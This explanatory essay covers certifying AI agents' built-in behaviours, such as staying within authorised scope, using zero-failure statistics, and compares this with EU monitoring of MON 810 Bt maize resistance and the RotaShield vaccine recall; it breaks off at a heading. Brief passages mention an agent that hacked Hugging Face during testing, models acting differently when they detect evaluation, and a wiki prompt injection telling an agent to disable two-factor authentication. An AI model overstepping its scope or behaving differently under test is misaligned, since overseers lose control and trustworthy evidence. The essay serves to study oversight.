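# Certifying and monitoring built-in behaviours of learned systems before and after deployment

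## Built-in behaviours and what it means to certify one

A built-in behaviour is one that a developer intended, trained or designed into a system and claims the system has. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are learned systems, and so is much of the software that driverless cars use to recognise their surroundings. Certifying a built-in behaviour means issuing a certificate, which is an evidence-backed statement that the behaviour holds under specified conditions with a specified level of confidence. Monitoring begins once people use the system and checks whether the behaviour still holds.

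Refusal is the most familiar built-in behaviour. Anthropic trains its model Claude to refuse any help with biological weapons, whoever asks and whatever reason they give. Another example is a driverless car stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, as traffic law requires of human drivers. A third is an AI agent staying within its authorised scope. Agents are models that use software tools to do things such as book flights, edit files and send messages, and an agent's authorised scope is the set of actions and targets it has permission to use for a task. Developers will usually claim that their agents stay within scope, and this claim matters because agents have already failed to do so. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* cites OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI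 models, during testing.

### What counts as built in

A built-in behaviour is what a system does across all the occasions that call for it, so one success proves very little. One success is enough to prove a capability, which is only something the system can do. For example, an agent may be able to break into a server but never do so without permission. Certifying that behaviour means establishing that the agent always holds back without permission, not that it is able to break in.

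Training also has side effects, which the developer neither intended nor claims. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the company's published intentions, and it classes such cases as serious bugs. Some side effects are welcome. OpenAI used to instruct its models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but it reports that newer models learn to do this without the instruction during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs. Such a habit becomes a built-in behaviour only when the developer claims it, because nobody can hold the developer to it before then.

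In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between a built-in behaviour and a rule that ordinary software enforces around the model. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $4,000 on a business trip. The payment system may reject any charge above $4,000, and an engineer can read and test that rule like any other code. Or the agent itself may decline to book a $4,200 trip and check with the user, which is a built-in behaviour. Neither case leads to overspending, so a test of the whole product cannot show which layer prevented it. A customer who connects the same model to a different payment system keeps only the built-in behaviour. Both layers are useful, and OpenAI relies on both, but a certificate has to specify which one it covers.

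### How developers state a behaviour and train it

OpenAI first published the Model Spec, a public document describing how it intends its models to behave, in 2024. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives every rule a level of authority. Users, developers and OpenAI itself cannot override a root-level rule in conversation. A user can switch off a user-level rule with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a guideline, so a request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

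OpenAI put the rule on scope at root level in that edition. The agent and user must share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must pause for approval. The agent must stay within this scope even when stepping outside it would serve the user better. It must stop when a timer runs out, and any agent it hands work to must keep to the same limits. OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, cutoff time and maximum cost, so that the platform can check and audit it.

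The current edition dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, but kept the strict treatment of scope. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a trip to London with a ceiling of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, neither of which the agent may exceed even in the user's interest. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the old and new texts and notes an addition that bars the model from getting round a restriction by delegation or indirect action. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), citing OpenAI's change log, reports that the control of side effects, meaning unintended consequences of an agent's actions such as files it deletes along the way, moved to user level. In 2025 that rule was at root level. An agent may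 now skip the precaution if its user explicitly says so, which the older text did not allow.

A certificate has to name the edition of the specification as well as the version of the model. The October 2026 edition came only ten weeks after the previous one, and in the 2025 text OpenAI directed each model to follow the edition it was trained on and to ignore earlier and later ones.

Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution, which it published in full in January 2026. Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, according to *Claude's constitution*. thezvi writes that OpenAI uses rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. This difference matters for certification because two graders can usually agree on whether an agent spent more than $4,000, but will agree less often on whether it acted with care. The constitution also contains a few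 hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, which can be tested in much the same way as OpenAI's rules.

Neither document is a certificate, and neither company claims it is. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of what its models do. Anthropic warns in *Claude’s new constitution* that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the text.

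The gap comes from how a written rule gets into a model. A language model computes its output from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. In outline, the developer generates example conversations that fit the document, or has the model write several answers and ranks them by how well they fit. An algorithm then shifts the weights to make fitting answers more probable. The result is a tendency spread over a very large number of weights. No line of code compares a price with $4,000, so an inspector cannot confirm the behaviour by reading the code.

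Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values. The text was not in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, wrote that the model seemed to have learned it during training, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had trained the model on it. The recital is good evidence that the document left a trace in the weights but poor evidence of how the model will act, since a model can recite a spending rule and still overspend.

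OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec:

- training lags behind revisions of the text;
- training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident;
- real use throws up rare situations that no training process covers;
- a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it astray elsewhere.

Only the first of these goes away with time. The last is especially difficult for a certifier because models with and without the fault give the same answers on familiar cases.

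### From a promise to a testable claim

No test could refute the promise "Our agent respects the limits you set." To make it testable, the developer has to specify the behaviour, the operating domain, the tolerated failure rate and the confidence level. For example, the developer might claim with 95% confidence that the agent acts outside its authorised scope on at most 1 task in 10,000, for a stated range of tasks, tools and users.

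Defining the behaviour means deciding in advance what counts as a failure. Clubic describes a case from the current Model Spec in which an agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the agent must stop, because fraudsters often begin by requesting such a change. A $3,000 payment to the new account would be a failure even though it is under the limit, and a grader who checks only amounts would miss it. The developer also has to decide how to score an attempt that surrounding software blocks. If the claim is about the model, the attempt should count as a failure, because the model stepped outside its scope and another product might not have stopped it.

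The operating domain is the range of inputs, users and settings for which the developer makes the claim. OpenAI's 2025 text describes an agent following security instructions on a company's internal wiki, where an attacker has inserted an instruction to disable two-factor authentication. An agent may keep to its scope almost perfectly on ordinary pages and fail often on pages that an attacker has altered. A developer can exclude altered pages from the domain but must say so, and a customer whose agent reads the open web then learns little from the certificate.

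The failure rate is the share of relevant occasions on which the behaviour does not occur. For the school bus, the relevant occasions are encounters with stopped buses, not miles driven, and for refusals they are requests in the forbidden class, not all requests. The choice is less obvious for agents, because many tasks give an agent no reason to leave its scope. A developer who adds thousands of these tasks to a test will report a lower failure rate for the same model, so the mix of tasks in the test has to match the mix in the stated domain. Deciding what rate to tolerate requires a judgement about harm and volume. An agent that handles a million tasks a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 fails a hundred times a day.

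At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate is above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true, which would also depend on what one believed about the system before the test.

### How many failure-free trials the claim needs

Let p be the probability that the behaviour fails on a single trial. The trial goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

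1 − (1 − p)^n

For the running claim, p is 0.0001. If an agent fails at exactly this rate, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching it. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 tasks and 95% with 30,000.

The same expression gives an upper bound on the failure rate of an agent that has completed n tasks without a failure. At 95% confidence, the bound is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the exact calculation gives 29,956 tasks and the approximation gives 30,000.

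Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors have used it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it holds for more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

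The table applies the calculation to all three examples. The rates for the refusal and the bus are illustrative. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

| Behaviour | Operating domain | Tolerated failure rate | Confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays within its authorised scope | Stated tasks, tools and users | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 95% | about 30,000 |
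| Chatbot refuses help with biological weapons | Requests in stated languages, disguised ones included | 1 in 1,000 such requests | 99% | about 4,600 |
| Car stops for a school bus | Public roads in stated cities, day and night | 1 in 100,000 encounters | 95% | about 300,000 |

Along with its 2026 essay, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Such a suite is good at finding rules that a model plainly ignores, but it has too few examples per rule to show that a model rarely breaks any particular one. If a model passes all ten scenarios that test a rule, for example, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that rule is still about 26%.

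According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the formula holds only if events are independent, there are only two possible outcomes and the probability is constant. Thirty thousand near-copies of one task are not independent trials. The requirement of constant probability causes the most trouble after release, because p stays constant only as long as the model and its use stay as they were in the test.

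### Why the evidence has to come both before and after release

Pre-release assessment covers all the evidence a developer gathers before a system reaches users. It comes first because some failures cannot be undone. If an agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, for example, the damage is done before anyone records the failure. Before release, the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back. Testers can also stage rare situations, such as a school bus at night in heavy rain, and grade every trial, whereas users may never notice that an agent opened a folder without permission.

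But a test of 30,000 tasks can easily miss rare failures. If some unusual combination of tools and instructions makes the agent fail once in a million tasks, the test has about a 3% chance of showing it. If the deployed agent handles a million tasks a day, users will run into the failure about once a day.

Pre-release evidence also depends on the model behaving in the test as it will in use. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently. OpenAI tries to address this by specifying that its models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. But following that instruction is itself a built-in behaviour, and a test that relies on it cannot also confirm it. Records from real use can confirm it at least in part, because they show whether the agent fails more often on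 real tasks than on comparable test tasks.

Systems change after certification. Developers retrain their models, and further training can weaken a behaviour that nobody meant to change. If a developer certified an agent in March and changed its weights in June, the 30,000 trials without a failure were run on a model that customers no longer use. Customers also connect new tools, and people find uses outside the operating domain. Post-deployment surveillance, the organised observation of a system in use, is the way to detect these changes, but it cannot replace the first test because it relies on failures that have already affected someone.

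## How engineered crops are approved and then monitored

Since the 1990s, regulators of engineered crops have combined evidence from before and after release. Scientists alter the DNA of these crops in the laboratory, usually to add a trait that breeders could not easily get by crossing plants. MON 810, a maize developed by Monsanto, has one of the longest records. It carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, that makes it produce Cry1Ab, a protein that kills certain caterpillars that eat it. Its targets in Europe are the European corn borer and the Mediterranean corn borer, two moths whose larvae tunnel through maize stalks.

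MON 810's built-in behaviour is killing those larvae. A maize plant is not a learned system, but its seller claims it will behave in a certain way, regulators approved it on evidence, and someone has to check each year that the claim still holds. The European Union authorised MON 810 for cultivation in 1998. *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026) puts the area planted in 2024 at 70,317 hectares, almost 99% of it in Spain. It is one of the annual reviews in which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses monitoring reports from Bayer, which took over Monsanto.

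### What regulators approve

Developers insert the new gene into many plant cells and grow a plant from each. The DNA lands in a different place each time, and each insertion counts as a separate "event". Conko, Kershen and colleagues (2016), in *A risk-based approach to the regulation of genetically engineered organisms*, write that a developer may need hundreds or thousands of events to find one worth selling. Regulators then assess only that event. MON 810, for example, is a single event, and maize with the same gene in another position would need its own dossier and approval. Events are assessed separately because the DNA could land inside one of the plant's own genes and disrupt it, with unintended effects.

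Approval also covers the plant's descendants. Breeders have crossed MON 810 into many maize varieties since 2003, all of which carry the same insertion. Crosses between two approved events are handled separately. The European Commission's *About monitoring plans and reports* lists reports for NK603 × MON 810, which crosses MON 810 with a herbicide-tolerant maize, separately from those for MON 810.

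A dossier normally starts with a molecular description, in which the applicant reports where the insert sits in the genome, how many copies there are, whether they are complete and whether later generations inherit them unchanged. The applicant also tests the new protein for toxicity and the potential to cause allergies, and the results can end a project. CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, withdrew an engineered pea after tests raised concerns about allergies, although Conko and colleagues cite a later study suggesting that the withdrawal was unnecessary.

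The applicant next grows the engineered maize beside a close relative that lacks the insert and compares their nutrients, natural toxins, yield and growth. Nobody can test a whole food for every possible harm, so assessors look for differences from a food that people have long eaten safely and consider what each difference means. The plants come from field trials, which begin in confined plots because nobody yet knows how the crop will behave outdoors. In 1987 the US National Research Council advised regulators to consider how familiar the plant and the site are, how well experimenters can confine the plant, and what harm it might do if it escaped.

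Assessors may also recommend conditions of use. For example, EFSA recommended a distance of 20 metres between MON 810 and protected habitats where sensitive species may live, because MON 810 pollen drifts onto wild plants where the caterpillars of harmless butterflies feed. EFSA's models suggest that species extremely sensitive to Cry1Ab could be at risk, though nobody has yet identified such a species. Spanish law does not require the 20-metre distance, and Bayer's report for 2024 contained no data on whether farmers keep it.

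The most important condition for the built-in behaviour concerns resistance. If corn borers evolve to survive Cry1Ab, the maize loses its protection even though the plant has not changed. Monsanto therefore drew up a plan to delay resistance and offered to report the results to the authorities. The plan requires farmers with more than 5 hectares of MON 810 to plant a refuge, a block or strip of ordinary maize in or near the engineered field.

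### How a refuge slows resistance

A moth has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Alleles are different versions of a gene, and a resistance allele helps a larva survive the toxin. Resistance is recessive if a larva needs two resistance alleles to survive. MON 810 is meant to produce enough Cry1Ab to kill larvae with only one resistance allele.

Suppose 3% of the alleles in a population are resistance alleles and moths mate at random. Of 10,000 larvae, about 9 will have two resistance alleles, 582 will have one and 9,409 will have none. If all 10,000 feed on MON 810, only the 9 will survive. They can then breed only with each other, so all their offspring will be resistant.

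Now suppose a nearby refuge produces 900 ordinary moths. A resistant survivor then has only about a 1% chance of mating with another survivor. Nearly all its offspring inherit a single resistance allele and die if they feed on MON 810. Resistance alleles remain in the population, but the refuge keeps most of them in larvae that the maize can still kill.

This works only if resistance is recessive, the dose is high enough, the refuge is close enough for the moths to meet, and farmers plant it. In 2022, all 250 Spanish farmers in Bayer's survey said they had complied. Of these, 183 had planted a refuge and 67 were exempt because they grew less than 5 hectares. In 2024, 196 had planted a refuge, 46 were exempt, and 8 had not planted one although they were required to. Some of the 8 saw no need, and others relied on a neighbour's ordinary maize. EFSA gives compliance on the larger farms as 96.8%,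 but that figure includes the exempt farms. Without them, compliance was 196 out of 204, or 96.1%.

All these figures are self-reported by farmers, and they leave out clusters of small fields. Ten neighbours who each grow 4 hectares of MON 810 are individually exempt from planting a refuge, but together they expose the local moths to 40 hectares of it with no refuge. EFSA holds that the refuge rule should apply to such clusters, and Spain is using farm payment records to find them.

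### Case-specific monitoring and general surveillance

EU law requires monitoring for two purposes. Case-specific monitoring follows up a risk that the pre-approval assessment identified, which for MON 810 means resistance. General surveillance looks for harmful effects that nobody anticipated. The European Commission requires every application to include a plan for general surveillance, and for case-specific monitoring where the risk assessment calls for it. The company that holds the authorisation carries out the monitoring and reports on it. MON 810 came onto the market before general surveillance was compulsory, and Monsanto began surveillance voluntarily in 2005.

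General surveillance of MON 810 relies mainly on a farmer questionnaire, a complaint system and a yearly search of the scientific literature. For 2024, Bayer reported 250 completed questionnaires and 436 complaints about seed, none of which it attributed to the Bt trait. Of the 455 publications in its literature search, 5 were relevant. EFSA found no sign of unexpected harm to people, animals or the environment, as in every earlier year.

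That record covers two decades, but each year's evidence is limited. Only 38.3% of the farmers approached for 2024 took part, and their fields made up 6.1% of Spain's MON 810 area. If none of 250 farmers sees a problem, the zero-failure formula rules out only problems that affect more than about 1.2% of farms, and it assumes that the farmers are typical and would notice a problem. Many would not notice, since 86% of those who reported heavy corn borer attack could not tell the two species apart, and few farmers are likely to notice a slow decline in a butterfly. Spain's existing wildlife surveys cannot provide the missing evidence because they do not record where MON 810 grows.

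EFSA now suggests reducing general surveillance to the complaint system and the literature search, provided that Bayer improves both. It still wants Bayer to question farmers in Portugal for as long as the questionnaire continues. Dropping the questionnaire would lose little information about rare effects, since they could hardly be detected from 250 answers a year. The complaint system is a doubtful substitute because farmers are supposed to report damage that is "higher than expected", which EFSA considers too vague.

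### The record on resistance

Case-specific monitoring has found much more. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) reviews 73 cases from the first 25 years of Bt maize, cotton, soybean and sugarcane, each covering one pest species, one country and one Bt toxin. In 26 cases the pest had evolved practical resistance, meaning enough resistance to make the crop less effective in the field. Another 17 were early warnings, in which susceptibility had fallen for genetic reasons but the crop still worked. The remaining 30 showed no decline in susceptibility.

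Cases of practical resistance rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. Some of the increase may reflect wider planting and monitoring, which both add cases to count. But 26 out of 73 is more than a third, and all these crops had worked against their pests when they went on sale. Tabashnik and colleagues list conditions that favour lasting susceptibility, including abundant refuges, recessive resistance, rare resistance alleles and crops that produce several toxins. MON 810 produces only one toxin against corn borers, Cry1Ab, so larvae that survive it face no second toxin.

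Europe has no confirmed case of practical resistance to MON 810, but EFSA is concerned about north-eastern Spain. In 2021, Mediterranean corn borers caused unexpected damage to MON 810 plants in the province of Girona. Resistance is most likely to evolve in the surrounding region, because about 60% of its maize is MON 810 and the borers produce two generations a year.

Bayer's contractors test for resistance by collecting larvae from ordinary maize late in the season, rearing them to adulthood and letting them breed. They place the newly hatched offspring on food coated with a fixed dose of Cry1Ab and count how many moult (shed their skin to grow) within seven days. More than 99% should die or fail to moult. *Assessment of the 2022 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) found that Mediterranean borers from all three sampling zones did not reach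 this level. *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) reported the same for 2023, and it happened again in 2024. The table gives the results for Girona and a measure of how sensitive the tests on European borers were.

| Season | Mediterranean borer larvae from Girona that died or failed to moult (expected: over 99%) | Lowest resistance-allele frequency the European borer test could detect (recommended: 3%) |
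|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 95.7% | 5.5% |
| 2023 | 93.1% | 7.8% |
| 2024 | 91.8% | 7.8% |

Bayer disputes that these figures show resistance evolving. It found no significant trend across north-eastern Spain from 2016 to 2024, and in 2022 its comparison population of supposedly susceptible moths also fell short, at 96.8%. EFSA replies that Bayer has replaced this comparison population so often, because of disease and erratic results, that it cannot serve as a benchmark. EFSA also wants each zone judged separately, since a regional average can hide resistance that is beginning locally.

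Three yearly figures from Girona would not be convincing by themselves, because results vary a good deal from year to year. In Navarra, another of the zones, the result rose from 89.2% in 2022 to 97.5% in 2024, a bigger change than Girona's decline. But other evidence supports the decline in Girona. Besides the damage in 2021, two larvae from the same breeding cage survived the 2024 test and then moulted again on MON 810 leaves. Offspring of their siblings also showed reduced susceptibility, but a parasite destroyed the colony before the laboratory could find out why.

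None of the Mediterranean borers tested that year completed its development on MON 810 leaves. This is somewhat reassuring, but larvae in the field soon bore into the stalk, where the plant produces less toxin. EFSA concludes that reduced susceptibility "cannot be excluded".

### How many insects a test needs

EFSA recommends that monitoring be able to detect resistance alleles at a frequency of 3%, early enough to act before crops fail. The difficulty is that the test looks for resistant larvae, which are much rarer than resistance alleles. If q is the allele frequency, the share of larvae with two resistance alleles is q². For q = 0.03, this is 0.0009, or 0.09%. The number of larvae needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

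n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0009) ≈ 3,300

The calculation makes four assumptions:

- resistance depends on one gene and is fully recessive;
- moths mate at random across the sampled area;
- the tested larvae are unrelated;
- every resistant larva passes the test and every other larva fails it.

The test in Spain violates at least two of them. In 2024 the laboratory tested 3,324 Mediterranean borer larvae, almost exactly the number required, but they all descended from 1,036 adults, and siblings provide less information than unrelated larvae would. The test also did not cleanly separate resistant larvae from susceptible ones, because 138 larvae moulted on the treated food and only two of those moulted again on maize leaves. EFSA suspects that the dose is too high, which could hide partial resistance.

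EFSA's report gives 2024 detection limits of 3.1% for the Mediterranean borer, based on those 1,036 adults, and 7.8% for the European borer, based on only 166. Both figures equal 1/√n, where n is the number of adults. At that allele frequency, a sample of n unrelated insects would include one resistant insect on average, but would have only a 63% chance of including any. The chance reaches 95% at allele frequencies of about 5.4% for the Mediterranean borer and 13.4% for the European borer. The published limits therefore make the monitoring look more sensitive than it is, even before allowing for the other assumptions.

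By its own measure, Bayer narrowly met the 3% target for the Mediterranean borer in 2022, at 2.9%, and narrowly missed it in 2024. It has not met the target for the European borer since adopting the current test in 2016. The insects are hard to find. In 2024, 92% of the 36 sites searched for European borers had too few or none, and 64% of the larvae collected died before they could breed. Widespread planting of Bt maize can reduce corn borers across a region, so evidence about the trait is harder to gather when the trait works well.

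An F2 screen avoids much of the problem by looking for hidden alleles. The laboratory starts a family from one mated pair, which carries four alleles of the gene in total. It lets the offspring mate with one another and tests the grandchildren (the F2 generation). If one of the four alleles confers resistance, half the offspring carry it. A quarter of the matings are then between two carriers, and a quarter of the larvae from those matings inherit two copies. About 1 grandchild in 16 is therefore resistant, compared with 1 in 1,100 larvae in the wild population.

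The number of families, N, needed for a 95% chance of including at least one resistance allele follows from

(1 − 0.03)^(4N) = 0.05

This gives N ≈ 25 families, or 100 alleles. The calculation assumes that the founders are unrelated, that siblings mate at random, and that the laboratory tests enough grandchildren to recognise every family with a resistance allele. Testing 47 grandchildren per family gives about a 95% chance of finding a resistant one in an affected family. Allowing for the misses raises the requirement to 26 families, or about 1,200 larvae in total.

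EFSA asks for at least 100 families because it also wants to estimate the frequency of resistance alleles and use it to predict how resistance will spread. If none of 100 families had a resistance allele, the true frequency would probably be below about 0.75%. But the laboratory must keep every family alive for two generations, which can easily fail, as the loss of the 2024 colony shows. Bayer has agreed to replace the yearly test on Mediterranean borers with F2 screens from 2025, starting in Girona. EFSA wants the same for European borers, for which nobody has estimated the frequency of resistance alleles in the region.

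### Is approval too strict and monitoring too weak?

Critics disagree about whether approval is too strict or too lax. Those who think it too strict usually start from the distinction between hazard and risk. In the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz discuss how this distinction applies to gene editing. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, defines a hazard as something that can go wrong, such as an edit that changes the wrong gene. Risk also includes how likely the hazard is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, both of which depend on the use. MON 810's toxic pollen, for example, is a hazard to sensitive caterpillars, but it poses little risk where no such caterpillars live near maize fields.

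Charo presents US policy as an application of this idea. The coordinated framework of 1986 created no new law for genetic engineering and left existing agencies to regulate engineered products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that plants are engineered to make, the Department of Agriculture handles risks to crops, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates food. Novel products with more potential for injury, such as drugs, need approval before sale. Most foods of a familiar kind can be sold without prior approval, and the FDA can remove them if a problem appears.

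Conko and colleagues argue that in practice the agencies looked at the method used to modify a plant. As they described the rules in 2016, the EPA regulated a pest-killing substance made by a plant only if the developer had introduced or enhanced it with recombinant DNA, the standard technique for moving genes between organisms, so a breeder who increased a natural toxin by crossing plants faced no such review. The Department of Agriculture examined almost every engineered plant because the usual laboratory methods left behind a fragment of DNA from a listed plant pest.

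They base their case for reform on the record of conventional breeding. Breeders have produced more than 3,000 varieties by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals that cause random mutations, mostly without special safety review. Among hundreds of thousands of field-tested conventional varieties, they count two or three notable hazards, all involving toxins already known in the crop. They propose sorting plants by the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the breeding method, and reviewing only those that pose a real risk. Gregory Conko then headed the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, but readers can check the comparison themselves.

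The other complaint is about cost. In *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* (2025), Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth cite an industry report that approval for commercial production can cost more than $100 million, and say this has driven out universities and small firms. Of the 147 novel plants in their Canadian data, small and medium-sized firms developed 15 and public breeders only one. They blame rules triggered by the use of genetic engineering, but their data do not fully support this, because Canada regulates plants by their traits and multinationals still account for 89% of its approvals. The expense of producing evidence for regulators may matter more than what triggers the review.

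Engineered crops have a good safety record, which may mean that the reviews were unnecessary or that they kept bad products off the market, as CSIRO's tests on its pea may have done. Ordinary breeding has a similar record with much less review, which favours the first explanation. The safety record doesn't measure pest resistance, because a crop that no longer kills its pests can still be safe to eat.

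The opposite criticism is that monitoring is too weak and the seller controls it. Meunier (2024) makes this case in *In Spain, are some insects beginning to resist GM maize?*, published by Inf'OGM, a French outlet that campaigns on engineered organisms. Bayer draws up the questionnaire, pays for the insect tests and reports the results. After the damage in Girona, Bayer saw no need for measures to stop resistance spreading, because it did not think a whole population was affected and because farmers had already harvested the neighbouring fields. EFSA thought that when resistance evolves, the response should include halting sales and cultivation in the area, warning farmers and enlarging refuges.

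EFSA's reviews support much of this. EFSA, which can recommend action but cannot compel it, has asked for the 3% detection limit since 2016 and complains that Bayer often explains why a recommendation is impractical without offering an alternative. The shortage of insects is a fair excuse for small samples, but not for Bayer's failure to search MON 810 fields in Girona for damage or tell local farmers what to look for, since neither requires thousands of larvae. The first F2 screen there was due in 2025, four years and about eight moth generations after the damage.

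Both criticisms can be right, since one concerns assessment before approval and the other concerns monitoring afterwards. Assessors devote substantial resources to checking whether an insertion has disrupted a gene, though such disruption has rarely if ever harmed anyone. Resistance was widely expected and has appeared in a third of the cases studied, but monitoring for it depends on whether collectors can find enough caterpillars.

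### How far the comparison with AI carries

The strongest parallel between engineered crops and AI agents is that pests and users can adapt to them. Corn borers that survive Cry1Ab pass on the alleles that saved them, and people who want an AI agent to leave its authorised scope reuse the instructions that worked. The failure rate can therefore rise after approval even though the product is unchanged. An AI developer can also foresee this and set up case-specific monitoring, for example by counting attempts to act outside the scope and looking for new methods behind them.

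Users adapt much faster than moths, though. A resistance allele spreads over generations, of which there are two a year in north-eastern Spain, while an attacker can post a successful instruction online for thousands of others to copy the same day. Refuges also have no obvious equivalent for agents. They work because resistant moths that mate with ordinary ones produce offspring that the maize can kill, whereas an attack on an agent works just as well after people share it.

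The distinction between hazard and risk also applies well to AI agents. An agent's tendency to exceed its scope is a hazard, and the risk is far greater if the agent can make payments than if it can only read public web pages. Daniel Kluttz of Microsoft says in the podcast with Sullivan and Charo that his team similarly reviews AI products by use. The team looks more closely at products that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or infringe human rights. But a general-purpose model has far more uses than a maize plant, and a developer cannot assess them all in advance.

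Approval by event is harder to apply to learned systems. A biologist can locate the inserted gene in MON 810 and confirm that a new variety has inherited it intact, but nobody can inspect an agent's weights and confirm that a retrained version has kept a built-in behaviour. If regulators adopted the rule that each new insertion needs a new dossier, developers would therefore have to supply new evidence for every new set of weights. That would be a heavy burden for a developer who retrains a model every few weeks.

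The crop system can be slow because the product stays the same. In 2024 farmers planted maize with the same genetic insertion, MON 810, that the EU authorised in 1998, so each season adds evidence about it. Bayer's report on the 2024 season reached the Commission in November 2025, and EFSA published its assessment in August 2026, when farmers were already growing that year's crop. The findings were still useful because farmers were still planting MON 810. On the same timetable, a review of an AI agent would probably describe a model that its developer had already replaced several times.

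## What drugs, medical devices, aircraft and cars must show before and after sale

Regulators of drugs, medical devices, aircraft and cars combine evidence from before sale with evidence from use, as crop regulators do. They differ in how much they require at each stage and in change control, the rules that determine which changes to a certified product need new evidence or a new approval. Change control matters especially for learned systems because their developers retrain them often.

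| Regime | What the regulator approves | Evidence before sale | Surveillance after sale | Changes that need a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines (US) | One product for stated uses | Animal tests, then trials in people | Reports of side effects, follow-up studies | A new use or a major change in manufacture |
| Medical devices with AI (US) | One device for an intended use, sometimes with a plan for updates | Performance tests, plus clinical studies for riskier devices | Reports of injuries and malfunctions | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the plan covers them |
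| Aircraft | A design | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests | Fault reports, compulsory inspections and repairs | Major changes to the design |
| Cars (countries that apply UN rules) | A vehicle type | Tests and audits | Production checks and, for automated driving, reports from use | Changes that affect an approved feature |

### RotaShield and the limits of a trial

A company that wants to sell a new vaccine in the United States must test it on animals and then on progressively larger groups of people. The FDA decides from the results whether to license it. In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999 because it sometimes caused intussusception, an obstruction in which the bowel folds in on itself.

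The trials had contained a hint of this. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines had, in total, five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo, or about 5.0 per 10,000 against 2.2. But six cases are too few to establish a difference. If the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still have occurred in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time.

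Investigators later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before licensing, so the trials could have been expected to show roughly one extra case. The rule of three is too optimistic here because it assumes that the product caused every case. Intussusception also affects between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 children before their first birthday for other reasons, so researchers had to compare two groups, which takes far more infants than waiting for a single case.

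The FDA approved the rotavirus vaccine but had intussusception listed on the package insert as a possible side effect. Officials also added a search term for it to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports from doctors, manufacturers and parents. This case-specific monitoring worked. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, 15 reports led to a suspension of vaccination less than a year after the vaccine was introduced.

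Fifteen reports were enough to suggest a problem, but nobody could calculate the risk from them without knowing exactly how many infants had received the vaccine, so CDC ran two large investigations. They found that the risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose and 3 to 7 times after the second, with no increase after the third. The earlier trials had given no sign that the first dose was the most dangerous, because all five cases among vaccinated infants had followed a second or third dose.

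### What a trial of 70,000 infants could show

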